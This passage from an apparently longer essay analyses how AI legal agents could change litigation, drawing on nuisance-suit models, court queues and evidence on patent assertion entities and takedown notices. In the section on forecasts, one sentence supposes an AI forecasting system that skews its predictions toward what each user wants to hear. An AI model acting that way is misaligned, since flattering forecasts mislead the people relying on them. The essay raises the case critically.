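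Bone also expects defendants who face repeated claims to build a reputation for fighting. Suppose a firm gets one bad claim a year, which it could settle for $50,000 or fight for $20,000. If it discounts each future year by 10 per cent, settling them all would cost $500,000 in today's money. It could fight 24 claims in a row for $480,000 and still spend less if this deterred the rest. The deterrent works only if claimants hear about the firm's reputation, and Bone relies on their lawyers to tell them. Someone who files with the help of a chatbot may never find out, unless AI legal agents start tracking which defendants fight.

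Large defendants can also share costs between cases. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, a firm faces 1,000 similar suits and spends $20,000 on common preparation plus $50 on each suit. Its average cost is $70 per suit, so people won't sue if filing takes more than $70 worth of money and effort. AI reduces the effort of filing, but it may also reduce the $50 the firm spends on each suit. A landlord with one flat can't spread costs this way. If the model is right, early settlements of weak claims should depend on the cost of responding, not on the harm alleged, and small defendants should pay more per claim than firms that often face the same claim.

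The English rule stops the tactic completely in this model, because a claimant who drops the claim has to pay the defendant's $200. At the costs in the first example, the rule also makes claimants with more than a two-thirds chance of winning more willing to go to trial, so the total number of claims could rise or fall.

### When a threat to sue is credible

A defendant who can't tell whether a claimant is bluffing may pay even when responding would cost little. Bebchuk's *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (1987) models a defendant who makes one offer without knowing whether the claimant would go to trial. Katz's *The effect of frivolous lawsuits on the settlement of litigation* (1990) takes up the same subject.

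An invented example shows how Bebchuk's model works. Suppose a trial costs each side $2,000, and genuine claims are worth between nothing and $10,000 to the claimant after costs, with every value equally likely. If all claims are genuine, the defendant's best offer is $4,000, and 60 per cent of claimants refuse it and go to trial. If one claimant in ten is bluffing, the best offer falls to about $2,900, and 71 per cent of the genuine claimants go to trial. With two bluffers in ten, the figures are $1,500 and 85 per cent. Once bluffers make up more than about 29 per cent of claimants, the defendant offers nothing, so the bluffers drop their claims and everyone with a genuine claim has to go to trial.

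Weak claims hurt defendants and also people with sound claims. If AI makes weak claims cheaper to file and harder to recognise, we should expect defendants to offer less in settlement and more sound claims to go to trial. An AI legal agent could help a client with a sound claim by proving early that it is sound. Bebchuk makes a similar point about rules that require claimants to share information.

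Other models explain how a claimant can make a credible threat even when everyone knows that the case costs more than it is worth. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews several of them. One depends on when the claimant has to pay. Suppose the average award is $1,000 and a trial costs each side $1,400. A claimant who had to commit the full $1,400 at once would not go to trial. But if the cost is split into two stages of $700, a claimant who has already paid for the first stage will pay for the second, because $700 is less than $1,000. The defendant would then settle for about $1,000 to avoid the second stage, which makes the first $700 worth spending too. The threat is therefore credible from the start, and the defendant may settle before either side has spent anything.

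Bebchuk developed this idea in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996), and found in *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996) that splitting the costs of a lawsuit into smaller parts can help the claimant and never hurts. A lawyer may want a large payment in advance, whereas an AI legal agent can charge for one letter at a time. Paying for everything in advance can also make a threat to sue credible. Rasmusen gives the example of a company with a salaried lawyer who has nothing else to do. The company has already paid for the lawsuit, so it has little reason to back down. A monthly subscription to an AI legal agent could put an ordinary person in the same position.

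People may also sue to find out whether they have a case. *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) treats a lawsuit as an option that the claimant can abandon after learning more. Suppose it costs $100 to file and see the other side's documents. There is a 10 per cent chance that they prove a $3,000 claim, which would cost another $1,000 to finish. Someone who had to commit to the whole case would spend $1,100 for an average award of $300. Someone who can stop after seeing the documents pays $100 for a 10 per cent chance of gaining $2,000, which is worth $200 on average. If AI makes the first step cheaper, more people should file exploratory claims and drop them soon afterwards, though the defendant would still have to produce the documents each time.

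### Spending races

Litigation over good claims can also be wasteful if both sides try to outspend each other. Curl and colleagues argue that legal outcomes often depend on whether one side's work is better than the other's. Cheaper briefs and motions don't necessarily make winning cheaper, because the other side can produce more of them too.

The main example is discovery, the stage at which American litigants have to hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which could have reduced the cost, but they also created far more documents. Lawyers could request huge numbers of them to run up the other side's bills, or hand over so many that nobody could find the useful ones. Litigants had used similar tactics before. One side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them unpleasant to read. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average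 spending on large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that litigants produced more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial.

Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't enough evidence to say what digitisation caused. The spending figures are per company, so they could reflect more lawsuits as well as more expensive ones. Defence lawyers also have an interest in making discovery look wasteful. Still, there is no sign that cheaper searching led to lower bills.

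A simple contest shows how this can happen. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the claimant does e₁ units of work, the defendant does e₂ and each unit costs k, the claimant's expected gain is

100,000 × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − k × e₁

The defendant faces the same calculation in reverse. Each side does best by spending a quarter of the stake, or $25,000, when the other does the same. If one side cut its spending to $15,000, it would save $10,000 but lose $12,500 in expected value, because its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If it spent $35,000, the extra $10,000 would add only about $8,300 in expected value.

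In this model, the amount each side spends doesn't depend on k, the cost of a page of legal work. If a page costs $100, each side writes 250 pages. If AI cuts the cost to $10, each side writes 2,500 pages, still spends $25,000 and still has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The judge has to read 5,000 pages instead of 500.

If only one side gets the tenfold saving, it wins 91 per cent of the time and each side spends about $8,300. Total spending falls, but the outcome depends on who has AI rather than who is right. Each side therefore has a strong reason to get AI, and once both have it, each spends $25,000 again.

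The contest makes some strong assumptions:

- **More work always helps.** If the court allows only 250 pages a side, each side spends $2,500 at the new price, a saving of 90 per cent. Curl and colleagues mention page limits as one thing that could slow the race, and AI makes them much more valuable. They can't limit the research that goes into each page, however.
- **The merits don't matter.** If good evidence makes each of the claimant's pages nine times as persuasive, the claimant wins 90 per cent of the time and each side spends only $9,000. Races are most expensive when a case is close.
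- **Both sides can afford to compete.** A claimant with only $1,000 to spend would face an opponent who spends $9,000, and would win 10 per cent of the time. Cheaper pages for both sides wouldn't change this.
- **Nobody settles.** In practice, the prospect of spending $25,000 each gives both sides a good reason to settle early.

Races may also spread to disputes that used to be too small for them. In the contest model, each side would spend $225 on a dispute over a $900 deposit, less than an average American lawyer charges for an hour. Before AI, a tenant or landlord could buy little legal work for that amount, but now both can produce long written arguments.

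If Curl and colleagues are right, filings should get longer while legal spending per case stays about the same relative to the sum in dispute. Spending should fall most in courts with strict limits on what each side can file.

### Courts with a fixed number of judges

Shavell's model treats the public cost of a suit as a fixed amount. In a busy court, a new case also makes other people wait longer, and the added delay grows with the number of cases already pending.

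Suppose a judge can decide an average of ten cases a month, and an average of n new cases arrive each month at random times. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from filing to decision is 1/(10 − n) months. That is about two weeks when n is 8, one month when n is 9, and ten months when n is 9.9. A 10 per cent rise in filings, from 9 to 9.9 a month, therefore makes the average wait ten times as long.

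When there are nine new cases a month, an extra case waits about one month and adds about nine months to other people's combined wait. When there are 9.5, it adds about 38 months. Near the court's limit, this delay to others can easily outweigh every other cost of a small claim.

Real waits won't grow quite like this, because some people will settle or give up. But delay is a bad way to choose which claims to discourage. It deters people who need the money soon, whether or not their claims are good, and benefits defendants who can keep the money in the meantime. Curl and colleagues expect claimants to accept worse settlements as courts get slower.

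Judges may also spend less time on each case. Arbel cites research by Bert Huang, who found that a surge in appeals from administrative agencies led American appeals judges to examine ordinary civil appeals less closely. Extra cases can therefore lead to worse decisions, which are much harder to measure than delays.

Arbel is most worried that courts and legislatures will protect judges' time by making it harder to win. He compares legal rules to thermostats that officials turn down when there are too many cases. After a surge in prisoners' lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to go through the prison's own grievance process before suing. In decisions in 2007 and 2009, the Supreme Court required complaints to show that a claim was plausible, largely because discovery had become so expensive. According to a study Arbel cites, this requirement had little effect on filing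 except among self-represented litigants.

If the same thing happens with AI, people who can finally afford to sue may have weaker rights when they get to court. The rules may not even keep out weak claims. Requiring a detailed, plausible complaint discourages such claims partly because the complaint takes effort to write, and AI removes almost all of that effort. Courts might have to keep raising the standard, which would be hardest on people without good AI.

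Arbel thinks courts should use AI, both to manage cases and to help judges in their chambers, and that they should start testing it before a surge in claims forces them to. He accepts that AI makes mistakes but thinks we should compare it with the realistic alternatives, such as higher fees, narrower rights and long delays. Hiring enough judges would be very expensive. Curl and colleagues report Arbel's calculation that moving all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 per cent.

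The queue example partly supports his argument. If AI helped the judge decide 11 cases a month instead of ten, the ten-month wait would fall to less than one month. But a faster court would also attract people the delay had deterred. Curl and colleagues cite an early report that AI is helping Brazilian courts resolve cases faster, but they doubt that judges can keep up if filing keeps getting cheaper. They want people to keep the right to a human judge, and suggest AI arbitration as a faster option for those who freely choose it.

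Arbel says a doubling of litigation is "not implausible". Curl and colleagues describe him as predicting a two- to fivefold increase, but he uses those figures for the potential growth, most of which he says won't become lawsuits. He says readers should consider his 2025 essay's central claim disproven if AI has had no meaningful effect on litigation within five to eight years of its publication. To confirm his worry about rights, we would need to see not just more filings but also courts dismissing more claims of the same quality, or legislatures tightening the rules in response.

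### Better contracts and better forecasts

AI could also prevent some disputes. Thompson (2026, *Hyperlaw*) gives the example of someone buying a used van, who can pay a lawyer to write a contract that says who pays if the battery dies, or save the money and go to court if something goes wrong. AI makes the detailed contract cheaper, which should mean fewer disputes. But it also makes going to court cheaper, which reduces the incentive to write the contract. According to Thompson, the result depends on which cost falls by the larger percentage.

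He expects contracts to become more complete for things like large construction projects, where any gap could be expensive, and perhaps less complete for mass-produced goods. People who crash into each other have no contract to improve, so accident claims should grow faster than contract claims. This prediction should be testable, because court records usually distinguish between the two.

AI may also change how many disputes settle. Suppose $10,000 is at stake, the claimant thinks the chance of winning is 70 per cent and the defendant thinks it is 50 per cent. If a trial costs each side $2,000, the claimant will take anything above $5,000 and the defendant will pay up to $7,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $500 each, the claimant wants at least $6,500 and the defendant will pay at most $5,500, so they go to trial. Thompson concludes that AI will send more disputes to trial.

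But AI could help the two sides agree on the likely result. If they both consult a good forecasting system and their estimates move to 60 and 55 per cent, the claimant will accept as little as $5,500 and the defendant will pay up to $6,000, so they can settle even when trials are cheap. A system that skewed its forecasts towards what each user wanted to hear would push their estimates further apart.

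Thompson's conclusion also assumes that trials get cheaper. If Curl and colleagues are right that both sides will do more work instead, legal bills won't fall and there is no reason for settlements to become less common. Data on legal spending and trial rates could help settle this. If Thompson is right, spending per trial should fall and the share of cases that go to trial should rise.

### Bargaining between agents

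Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes a future in which AI agents make many lawsuits unnecessary. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that suits them both if bargaining were cheap enough. Usually it isn't, because people have to find each other, negotiate and make sure everyone keeps their word. Krier thinks AI agents could do this for almost nothing. A delivery truck's agent could pay residents for the right to drive down their street, for example, or choose another route if they wanted too much. The agents of 10,000 residents could join together and name a price for a factory's extra pollution.

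In Shavell's example of factory smoke that damages paint, the homeowners' agents could agree on a filter or a payment without anyone going to court.

Krier discusses several problems with the idea. One homeowner could hold out for an absurd price, so he suggests that neighbours pool their demands into a single offer. Somebody also has to decide whether the factory starts with a right to pollute or the neighbours start with a right to clean air, because that determines who pays. Poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money. Courts would still have to enforce the deals.

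In many small claims, the defendant already has the money. The agent of a landlord who is keeping a $900 deposit has little reason to offer any of it back unless the tenant can credibly threaten to sue. Cheap bargaining would probably work best when suing is cheap too, but it could also make nuisance claims more profitable. A company's agent might pay a $180 demand within seconds because paying costs less than responding.

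If Krier is right, the number of lawsuits per dispute should fall as agents become common on both sides, especially where it is clear who has which rights. To test this, researchers would need companies' own records of complaints and payments, because most deals would never appear in court data.

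## Evidence from patent assertion companies

A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application date. In 1980, patent suits were mostly between competitors, according to *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026). Roughly half now come from non-practising entities (NPEs), which own patents but don't make products. Most NPEs are patent assertion entities (PAEs), which critics call patent trolls. PAEs earn their money mainly by asserting patents against others.

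Patent assertion entities (PAEs) made patent infringement claims cheap to repeat long before AI chatbots existed, and economists have studied the results. We can use this evidence to check some of the models' predictions, such as that defendants will pay to avoid the cost of responding.

### How the business works

A PAE looks for a patent that covers something many companies do, because it can then use nearly the same argument against all of them. Suppose a PAE owns a patent on a way of displaying pictures in an online shop, and 100 shops do something similar. Preparing the case against the first shop costs $40,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time. Each further case costs only $3,000, because most of the argument is the same.

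If the PAE could sue only one shop, it would spend $40,000 for, say, a 60 per cent chance of a $50,000 settlement, and lose $10,000 on average. If it sues all 100 shops and 60 of them settle, it spends $337,000 and collects $3 million. It can drop the other 40 cases, so no court has to decide whether the patent is valid.

Some real campaigns look much like this. *patent trolls* (Masnick and Mullin, 2026), a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, describes a patent owner, Leigh Rothschild, whose companies are linked to more than 1,300 suits. A blogger quoted in the series says that Rothschild forms a separate company for each patent, sues many businesses and offers to settle for less than the cost of an initial defence, usually around $50,000. Another firm, IP Edge, added more than 150 defendants and took a case to trial for the first time in a single quarter of 2021, according to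 RPX's *IP Edge Keeps Up the Pace, Goes to Trial in Q3* (2021).

Putting each patent in its own company also protects the owner. If the PAE loses and a court orders it to pay the defendant's costs, the company holding the patent may have no money to pay them.

### What the companies' own records show

Most patent settlements are secret, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, ordered 22 patent assertion entities (PAEs) to hand over confidential records from January 2009 to September 2014. The FTC's *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016) also covers 327 affiliates that sent demands, sued or sold licences (permission to use a patent, which a PAE normally grants when it settles) in those years. Together, the PAEs and affiliates collected about $4 billion.

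The 22 firms followed two different business models. Litigation PAEs sued first and settled soon after, usually by licensing fewer than ten patents for a lump sum. They had little money of their own, so they promised a share of the proceeds to their lawyers and to the people who sold them patents. Portfolio PAEs raised money from investors, bought hundreds or thousands of patents and usually negotiated a licence to the whole collection without suing.

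| | Litigation PAEs | Portfolio PAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that answered the FTC | 18 | 4 |
| Share of lawsuits | 96% | 4% |
| Share of licences | 91% | 9% |
| Licence revenue | about $800 million | about $3.2 billion |
| Licences that followed a lawsuit | 93% | 29% |
| Size of licences | 77% under $300,000 | 65% over $1 million |

Surveyed patent lawyers estimated that defending an NPE suit through the end of discovery costs between $300,000 and $2.5 million. Most Litigation PAE licences cost less than $300,000. The FTC therefore suggested that these settlements may depend on the cost of discovery rather than the value of the technology, as Rosenberg and Shavell's model of nuisance suits would predict. Two-thirds of the cases that settled did so within a year.

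Low prices alone don't prove that the claims were bad. A small payment may be a fair price for a minor infringement, and in the FTC's comparison of wireless chip patent owners, 48 per cent of manufacturers' paid licences also brought in less than $300,000. But manufacturers sued before granting only 1 per cent of their licences, while Litigation PAEs sued before granting nearly 90 per cent. The FTC didn't try to judge the merits of each case, but it found that no PAE in the wireless comparison won damages from a court in those years. About a quarter of the Litigation PAEs' finished wireless cases ended without a settlement, generally because the court ruled for the defendant or the PAE withdrew.

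Patent assertion entities (PAEs) can threaten expensive litigation at little risk to themselves. They have few documents to hand over in discovery, and because they don't make anything, defendants can't countersue them for infringement.

Many of their targets weren't technology companies. More than three-quarters of the patents involved software, yet retailers received 17 per cent of the demands and made up 10 per cent of the defendants, probably often because they used software written by others. Of the companies these PAEs sued, 73 per cent faced only one suit from any of them. Bone expected defendants to discourage weak claims by building a reputation for fighting, but a shop that expects only one patent suit has little reason to spend $300,000 building that reputation.

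### What the suits cost

In *The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes*, Bessen and Meurer (2014) estimated that defendants paid $29 billion in 2011, which is the best-known estimate. It includes lawyers' bills, licence fees and other direct payments, but not the time of the defendants' own engineers and managers. Their summary in PLI's *The Cost of NPE Litigation* gives an equivalent figure of $6.5 billion for 2005.

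The estimate combines a survey with a database of lawsuits, both from RPX, a company that helps businesses manage the risk of patent suits. RPX invited about 250 companies to take the survey. Of these, 82 supplied figures for lawsuits, and 46 of the 82 also supplied figures for demands that never reached court. According to the database, 2,150 companies mounted 5,842 defences against NPEs in 2011.

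Dividing $29 billion by 5,842 gives about $5 million per defence, including the cost of demands that never became lawsuits. Yet the FTC found that most Litigation PAEs settled for less than $300,000. A few very large bills must therefore make up much of the total, and Bessen and Meurer say that the costs are highly skewed. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the 82 companies are typical, and they may well not be. RPX chose them from its clients and other companies it had relationships with, and companies with expensive patent problems have more reason to know RPX and to fill in a long spreadsheet about those problems. The Coalition for Patent Fairness, an industry group that campaigned for patent reform, partly funded the survey.

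*Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System* (Schwartz and Kesan, 2014) criticises the method, and also the definition of an NPE, which is broad enough to include universities and individual inventors. Bessen and Meurer reply that such owners bring relatively little of the litigation. A more serious objection is that licence fees only move money from defendants to patent owners, so they aren't a cost to society. Intellectual Ventures, which had a stake in the argument because it owns a very large number of patents, quickly publicised the criticism in *Is $29B the Point?* (2013).

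Bessen and Meurer think much of the cost is a real loss. In earlier work, they used share price movements when NPEs sued to estimate that listed American companies lost about $80 billion in value a year. That figure includes costs the survey left out, such as disruption and lost sales. But share prices also fall when investors expect a company to pay for a licence, so the figure doesn't separate real losses from transfers.

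A study by Catherine Tucker, which they describe, is better evidence of a loss to society. An NPE sued several makers of medical imaging software, and their sales of that software fell by a third relative to their sales of text-based medical software and to other firms' sales of imaging software. Tucker attributes the drop to the firms not improving their products during the lawsuit. The $29 billion figure seems most useful as a high estimate of what defendants paid, and we don't have a good estimate of what society lost.

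### Whom they sue, and with which patents

Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) found in *Patent Trolls* that NPEs tend to sue companies with a lot of cash. If PAEs were simply enforcing good patents, they should sue whoever infringes them, however much cash the infringers have. An early version of the study used data on 720 NPEs and their 2,100 subsidiaries. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Kill a Patent Troll*, the companies with the most cash had about a 16 per cent chance of being sued by an NPE, roughly double the usual rate. Their chance of being sued by a company that makes products was below 5 per cent.

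Cohen and colleagues found that manufacturers, unlike NPEs, don't mostly sue companies with cash. This counts against the innocent explanation that a company with a lot of cash may also sell a lot of products and so infringe more patents, because manufacturers would then mostly sue those companies too. The published version of *Patent Trolls* also reports that NPEs were just as likely to sue when the cash was in a part of the business that had nothing to do with the patent. Some interest in cash is normal, since anyone with a good claim would rather sue someone who can pay, but it is harder to explain why cash mattered so much more to NPEs than to everyone else who sued these companies.

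Companies that settled with an NPE or lost to one in court substantially reduced their innovative activity afterwards. This could be partly because companies with weaker research prospects are more willing to settle. A post on a University of Akron blog called the study's 2014 draft "deeply flawed" and said that policymakers should ignore it. The study has since appeared in a leading management journal with the same main conclusions.

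PAEs are also selective about the patents they buy. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, and applicants have little say in who examines their applications, so similar inventions can end up with quite different patents. Feng and Jaravel (2020) used this variation in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights* and found that PAEs overwhelmingly buy patents granted by lenient examiners. These patents are more likely to lead to lawsuits, whether a PAE or an ordinary company owns them, and more likely to turn out to be invalid.

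PAEs found and used these bad patents but didn't create them. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, the patent office has about 8,000 examiners for more than 600,000 patents a year, or about 75 each. Jaravel thinks giving the office more resources to write clear patents would be a good investment. If so, some of the harm we blame on cheap enforcement comes from the bad patents themselves, and making suits more expensive would leave those patents in place.

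### What inventors get

The usual defence of PAEs is that they help inventors who can't afford to sue. An inventor with a good patent but no money can't credibly threaten to sue a large manufacturer, so the manufacturer can use the invention for free. A PAE can buy the patent, take on the risk and pay the inventor. If manufacturers expect this, they have more reason to pay inventors in the first place.

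Haber and Werfel tested part of this argument in a 2016 experiment. Their results support the idea that inventors sell to PAEs because they want money now and don't want to bear the risk of a lawsuit. The experiment did not measure how much real PAEs pay.

*The Patent Troll* (Abrams, Akcigit and colleagues, 2019) found some support for both sides of the debate over non-practicing entities (NPEs). According to ProMarket's *Are Patent Trolls Stick-Up Artists or Just Benign Middlemen?*, the study used financial details on tens of thousands of patents that NPEs held or traded between 1987 and 2014. NPEs earned higher fees from patents closer to the licensee's business, as we'd expect if they were matching inventions with users. But those patents were also more likely to end up in court, and follow-on innovation fell in fields where NPEs had bought patents.

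In their model, NPEs encourage people to invent things but discourage others from building on those inventions. The overall effect depends on how many infringers are innovators. A greater threat of suits mainly deters copying if most infringers only copy, but it makes innovation riskier if most are developing new products. This raises Shavell's question about deterrence again, with the complication that a firm's easiest way to avoid infringing a patent may be to invent less.

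The defence is much weaker if inventors get little of the money. The FTC asked how much PAEs had passed on, but their accounts were too inconsistent to compare. Some PAEs, for example, recorded a lawyer's share of the proceeds as a cost, and others as shared revenue. Bessen and Meurer examined the accounts of publicly listed NPEs and concluded that little of what defendants paid reached small inventors. A 2013 White House report that drew on their work said less than 25 per cent went to innovation, a broader category than payments to inventors. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that NPEs pass on significant sums.

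So inventors probably got well under a quarter of what defendants paid, but nobody has measured this for PAEs as a whole. The share may also have varied widely between inventors. An inventor who sold a patent outright to a Portfolio PAE got the money whatever happened later, whereas one who accepted a share of a Litigation PAE's proceeds was paid only if the PAE collected something.

### How the law made patents easier to fight

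Between 2006 and 2017, the Supreme Court and Congress reduced the pressure that a PAE could put on a defendant in several ways.

- **Injunctions.** A patent owner who won in court used to be able to stop the defendant from selling the product almost automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court required owners to show, among other things, that money wouldn't be enough. This is hard for a firm that only wants money, so most PAEs can no longer threaten to shut down a product.
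- **Joint suits.** The America Invents Act of 2011 stopped patent owners from suing dozens of unrelated companies in one case. NPEs rushed to file before it took effect. Afterwards they had to bring a separate case, and pay a separate court fee, for most defendants.
- **Review of granted patents.** The same act created inter partes review, which lets a company ask judges at the patent office to cancel a patent. This usually costs much less than a full trial, and a successful challenge protects everyone else the owner might have sued.
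- **Abstract ideas.** In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that putting an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. Defendants can raise this at the start of a case, before they pay for discovery.
- **Choice of court.** PAEs liked to sue in the Eastern District of Texas, where over 40 per cent of all patent cases once ended up. *TC Heartland* (2017) limited where owners can sue, and the district's share fell to about 10 per cent within a few years, according to Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026).

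It is hard to tell how much these changes reduced the number of suits. The Government Accountability Office found that PAEs' share of patent suits rose from 17 per cent in 2007 to 24 per cent in 2011, according to an FTC document, but more recent counts cover all NPEs, a broader group. The 2011 act also raised the number of suits by turning one case with 30 defendants into 30 cases.

Some of the protection has since gone. In October 2025, the director of the patent office took over the decision on whether to start a review and proposed new limits on them, as RPX's *Weekly Newsletter* (2025) reported. Companies have largely stopped asking. They filed only 106 petitions with the office's review board in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 354 a year earlier, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). (Unified Patents is an organisation that companies join to fight NPEs.)

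Many challengers now request a re-examination instead, in which the office reconsiders a patent and the challenger has little say after the request. But requests for reviews and re-examinations together were still 27 per cent lower in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. East Texas is again the busiest patent court, and it received more than half of all NPE suits in the third quarter.

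If settlements depend on the cost of defence, weaker protection should attract more suits. The 2025 figures fit this. NPEs added 2,236 defendants that year, nearly 19 per cent more than in 2024, according to RPX's *NPE and OpCo Filings Increased for Second Year in a Row* (2026). Unified Patents counted 4,531 patent suits of all kinds in 2025, up from 4,053. But the number of suits in the first quarter of 2026 was almost 22 per cent lower than a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026) offers one explanation, that patent owners are concentrating on fewer, more valuable cases.

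Filings then recovered to 1,166 in the third quarter, and NPEs brought 650 of them. The three quarters total about 3,030 suits, and at that pace the full year would reach roughly 4,040. That would be close to the 2024 total and well below the 2025 total, so there is no sign yet of a lasting surge.

### State laws against abusive letters

Some PAEs send letters demanding payment without suing, including to small businesses that have never dealt with a patent before. Vermont passed a law against bad-faith demands in 2013, and many other states followed. Under a typical law, the recipient can sue the sender, and a court can treat it as a sign of bad faith if the letter doesn't identify the patent or explain how the recipient infringes it.

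Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi (2019), in *Patent trolls and startup employment*, studied these laws in 32 states. The states passed them at different times, so the researchers could compare start-ups in states that already had a law with those in states that didn't. Employment at high-tech start-ups rose by 4.4 per cent after a law passed, mostly because of firms in information technology, which NPEs often target. The start-ups also found it easier to raise venture capital and to borrow against their patents.

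*Patent Trolls and the Market for Acquisitions* (Dayani, 2023) found that fewer small firms were bought after the laws passed. Perhaps some small firms had been selling themselves to larger ones that could afford to fight a patent suit.

These results are rather surprising because the FTC study found no PAE that made money from small licences by sending letters without suing. The FTC concluded that restricting letters wouldn't solve the problem on its own. But a letter can hurt a start-up even if the sender never gets paid, because the founders may have to hire a lawyer and tell investors about the threat. The FTC's sample of 22 firms may also have left out the worst letter-writers. The state laws regulate the sender's conduct without changing the patent itself, so they are a useful precedent for dealing with bulk demands from AI agents. An effect of 4.4 per cent is still large for fairly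 modest laws, and it would be good to see whether other researchers can replicate it.

### AI in patent suits

Before suing, a patent owner has to find a product that matches the wording of the patent. Specialists show the match in a claim chart, a table that links each part of the patent to a feature of the product. Making one by hand is slow and expensive. XLSCOUT's *Patent Infringement* advertises AI software that ranks possible targets and drafts preliminary charts for the most promising ones, which a lawyer then checks. In Y Combinator's *Patent Watch*, a start-up tells patent owners that they can begin turning their patents into revenue in ten minutes.

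Eldering gives a more independent view in *AI Patent Infringement Detection*. He has long worked in the business of making money from patents and had been sceptical of such software. He used five AI tools to look for products that might infringe one patent he knew well. They did in hours what would have taken analysts months, but their results differed considerably. No product appeared on all five lists, and the strongest candidate appeared on four. One tool produced 344 company-product combinations, many of which no other tool found. People still had to check the best leads, and the task was easier because the products had plenty of public documentation.

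Patent owners already use such tools. *The AI Arms Race in Patent Litigation*, by the law firm Fish & Richardson, says that claimants' lawyers are using AI to choose targets, check the strength of a case and prepare it more cheaply. The firm expects them to sue smaller companies over smaller sums, and expects the average case to be stronger. Patlytics' *AI-Powered Patent Infringement Detection* lists several law firms among the company's customers. Defendants use AI too, especially to search for older inventions that would make a patent invalid. IPWatchdog's *AI Prompts and Agentic Tools* (2026) advertises training for company lawyers who have to assess a patent demand quickly.

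The invented PAE with 100 targets shows why this might not lead to many more suits against large companies. The PAE already spends only $3,000 on each extra case and expects to collect $30,000, so these suits are worthwhile without AI. AI matters more for small targets. With a 60 per cent chance of a settlement, a $3,000 case is worth bringing only if the target would pay more than $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, a target that would pay $1,700 becomes worth suing.

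AI could also make weak patents more valuable by finding more products that seem to match them. But it could help PAEs drop bad cases early, and better searches by defendants would make weak patents worth less. The filing figures don't show which effect is larger, and changes at the patent office would make it hard to isolate AI's effect even if the number of suits rose sharply.

Using AI to write the arguments has had mixed results. In February 2026, a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned several of patent owner Lexos Media's lawyers for filing briefs with quotations and citations that AI had made up (Bloomberg Law, *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit*, 2026).

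### What carries over to AI legal agents

A tenant who uses AI to recover a $900 deposit has little in common with a PAE. The landlord can answer the claim with some receipts and a morning in court, so a bad claim is a weak threat. A PAE can threaten a defendant with at least $300,000 in legal bills. The landlord can also countersue the tenant over a broken door, but a company sued by a PAE can't countersue for patent infringement because the PAE has no products.

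Software patents are also harder to obey than deposit rules. A landlord can look up the 21-day rule, but a shop can't realistically check every software patent, and Bessen and Meurer argue that many are so vague that companies infringe them through no fault of their own. In Shavell's terms, the harm is hard to prevent, so patent suits have little deterrence benefit, whereas deposit claims can make landlords return deposits on time. The PAE studies are therefore too pessimistic a guide to claims that rest on clear rules.

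But some AI legal agents may have more in common with PAEs. The tenant sues once, but a claim-finding system with 500 clients can reuse the same argument 500 times, like a PAE with one patent and many targets. It could also search for the legal rules that are vaguest and most expensive to defend against, as PAEs chose patents from lenient examiners. A worrying example would be a system that looked for technical breaches of a broad consumer law on thousands of small companies' websites, especially if a company had to hire a lawyer to respond.

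Such a service might not serve its clients well either. It could accept $200 for each of 500 claims worth $900, because collecting a share of $100,000 this week is easier than fighting for $450,000. A PAE usually owns the patent and can settle on whatever terms it likes, but these claims would belong to the clients. Regulators could require the services to record what each client lost, what the defendant paid and how much of it reached the client, which would avoid the gaps that the FTC found in PAEs' accounts. Regulators could then check whether settlements rise with the client's loss or with the defendant's likely legal bill.

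## Evidence from other high-volume enforcement

Patent suits cost a lot to defend and often rest on vague rights. Most other bulk claims are simpler, such as those over copied films, missed credit card payments or delayed flights. These are closer to the claims that AI legal agents could bring for ordinary people. Some bulk enforcers recover money that people would never have claimed on their own, while others win mostly because defendants don't respond.

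### Copyright takedown notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law of 1998, lets a copyright owner get material taken off a website without suing. The owner sends a short notice to the website or search engine, which removes the material or the link and in return avoids liability for what its users copied. A user who objects can send a counter-notice. The platform then has to restore the material within 10 to 14 days, unless the owner sues.

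Platforms have good reason to remove material before checking whether a notice is valid. Suppose removing a lawful page costs a platform $10 in lost goodwill, while ignoring a valid notice leads the owner to sue and win $750, the usual minimum award for copying one work. The platform then loses less on average by removing the page whenever the notice has more than about a 1.3 per cent chance of being valid.

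*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) studied copyright owners' automated takedown requests. The researchers and a team of law students checked by hand a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that reached a public archive between May and October 2013, nearly all of them addressed to Google's web search. In 4.2 per cent of cases, the material plainly wasn't the work the owner had named. One request to remove a song by the singer Usher, for example, pointed to a film called "House of Usher". At that rate, about 4.5 million requests in six months had the wrong target.

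Another 28.4 per cent of requests were questionable for other reasons. Some didn't properly identify the work or the alleged copy, and 7.3 per cent of all requests concerned copying that the law might allow as fair use. The true figures may be higher, because in about a quarter of cases the page was gone and the researchers assumed the notice was right. Google helped fund the study but had no say in its methods.

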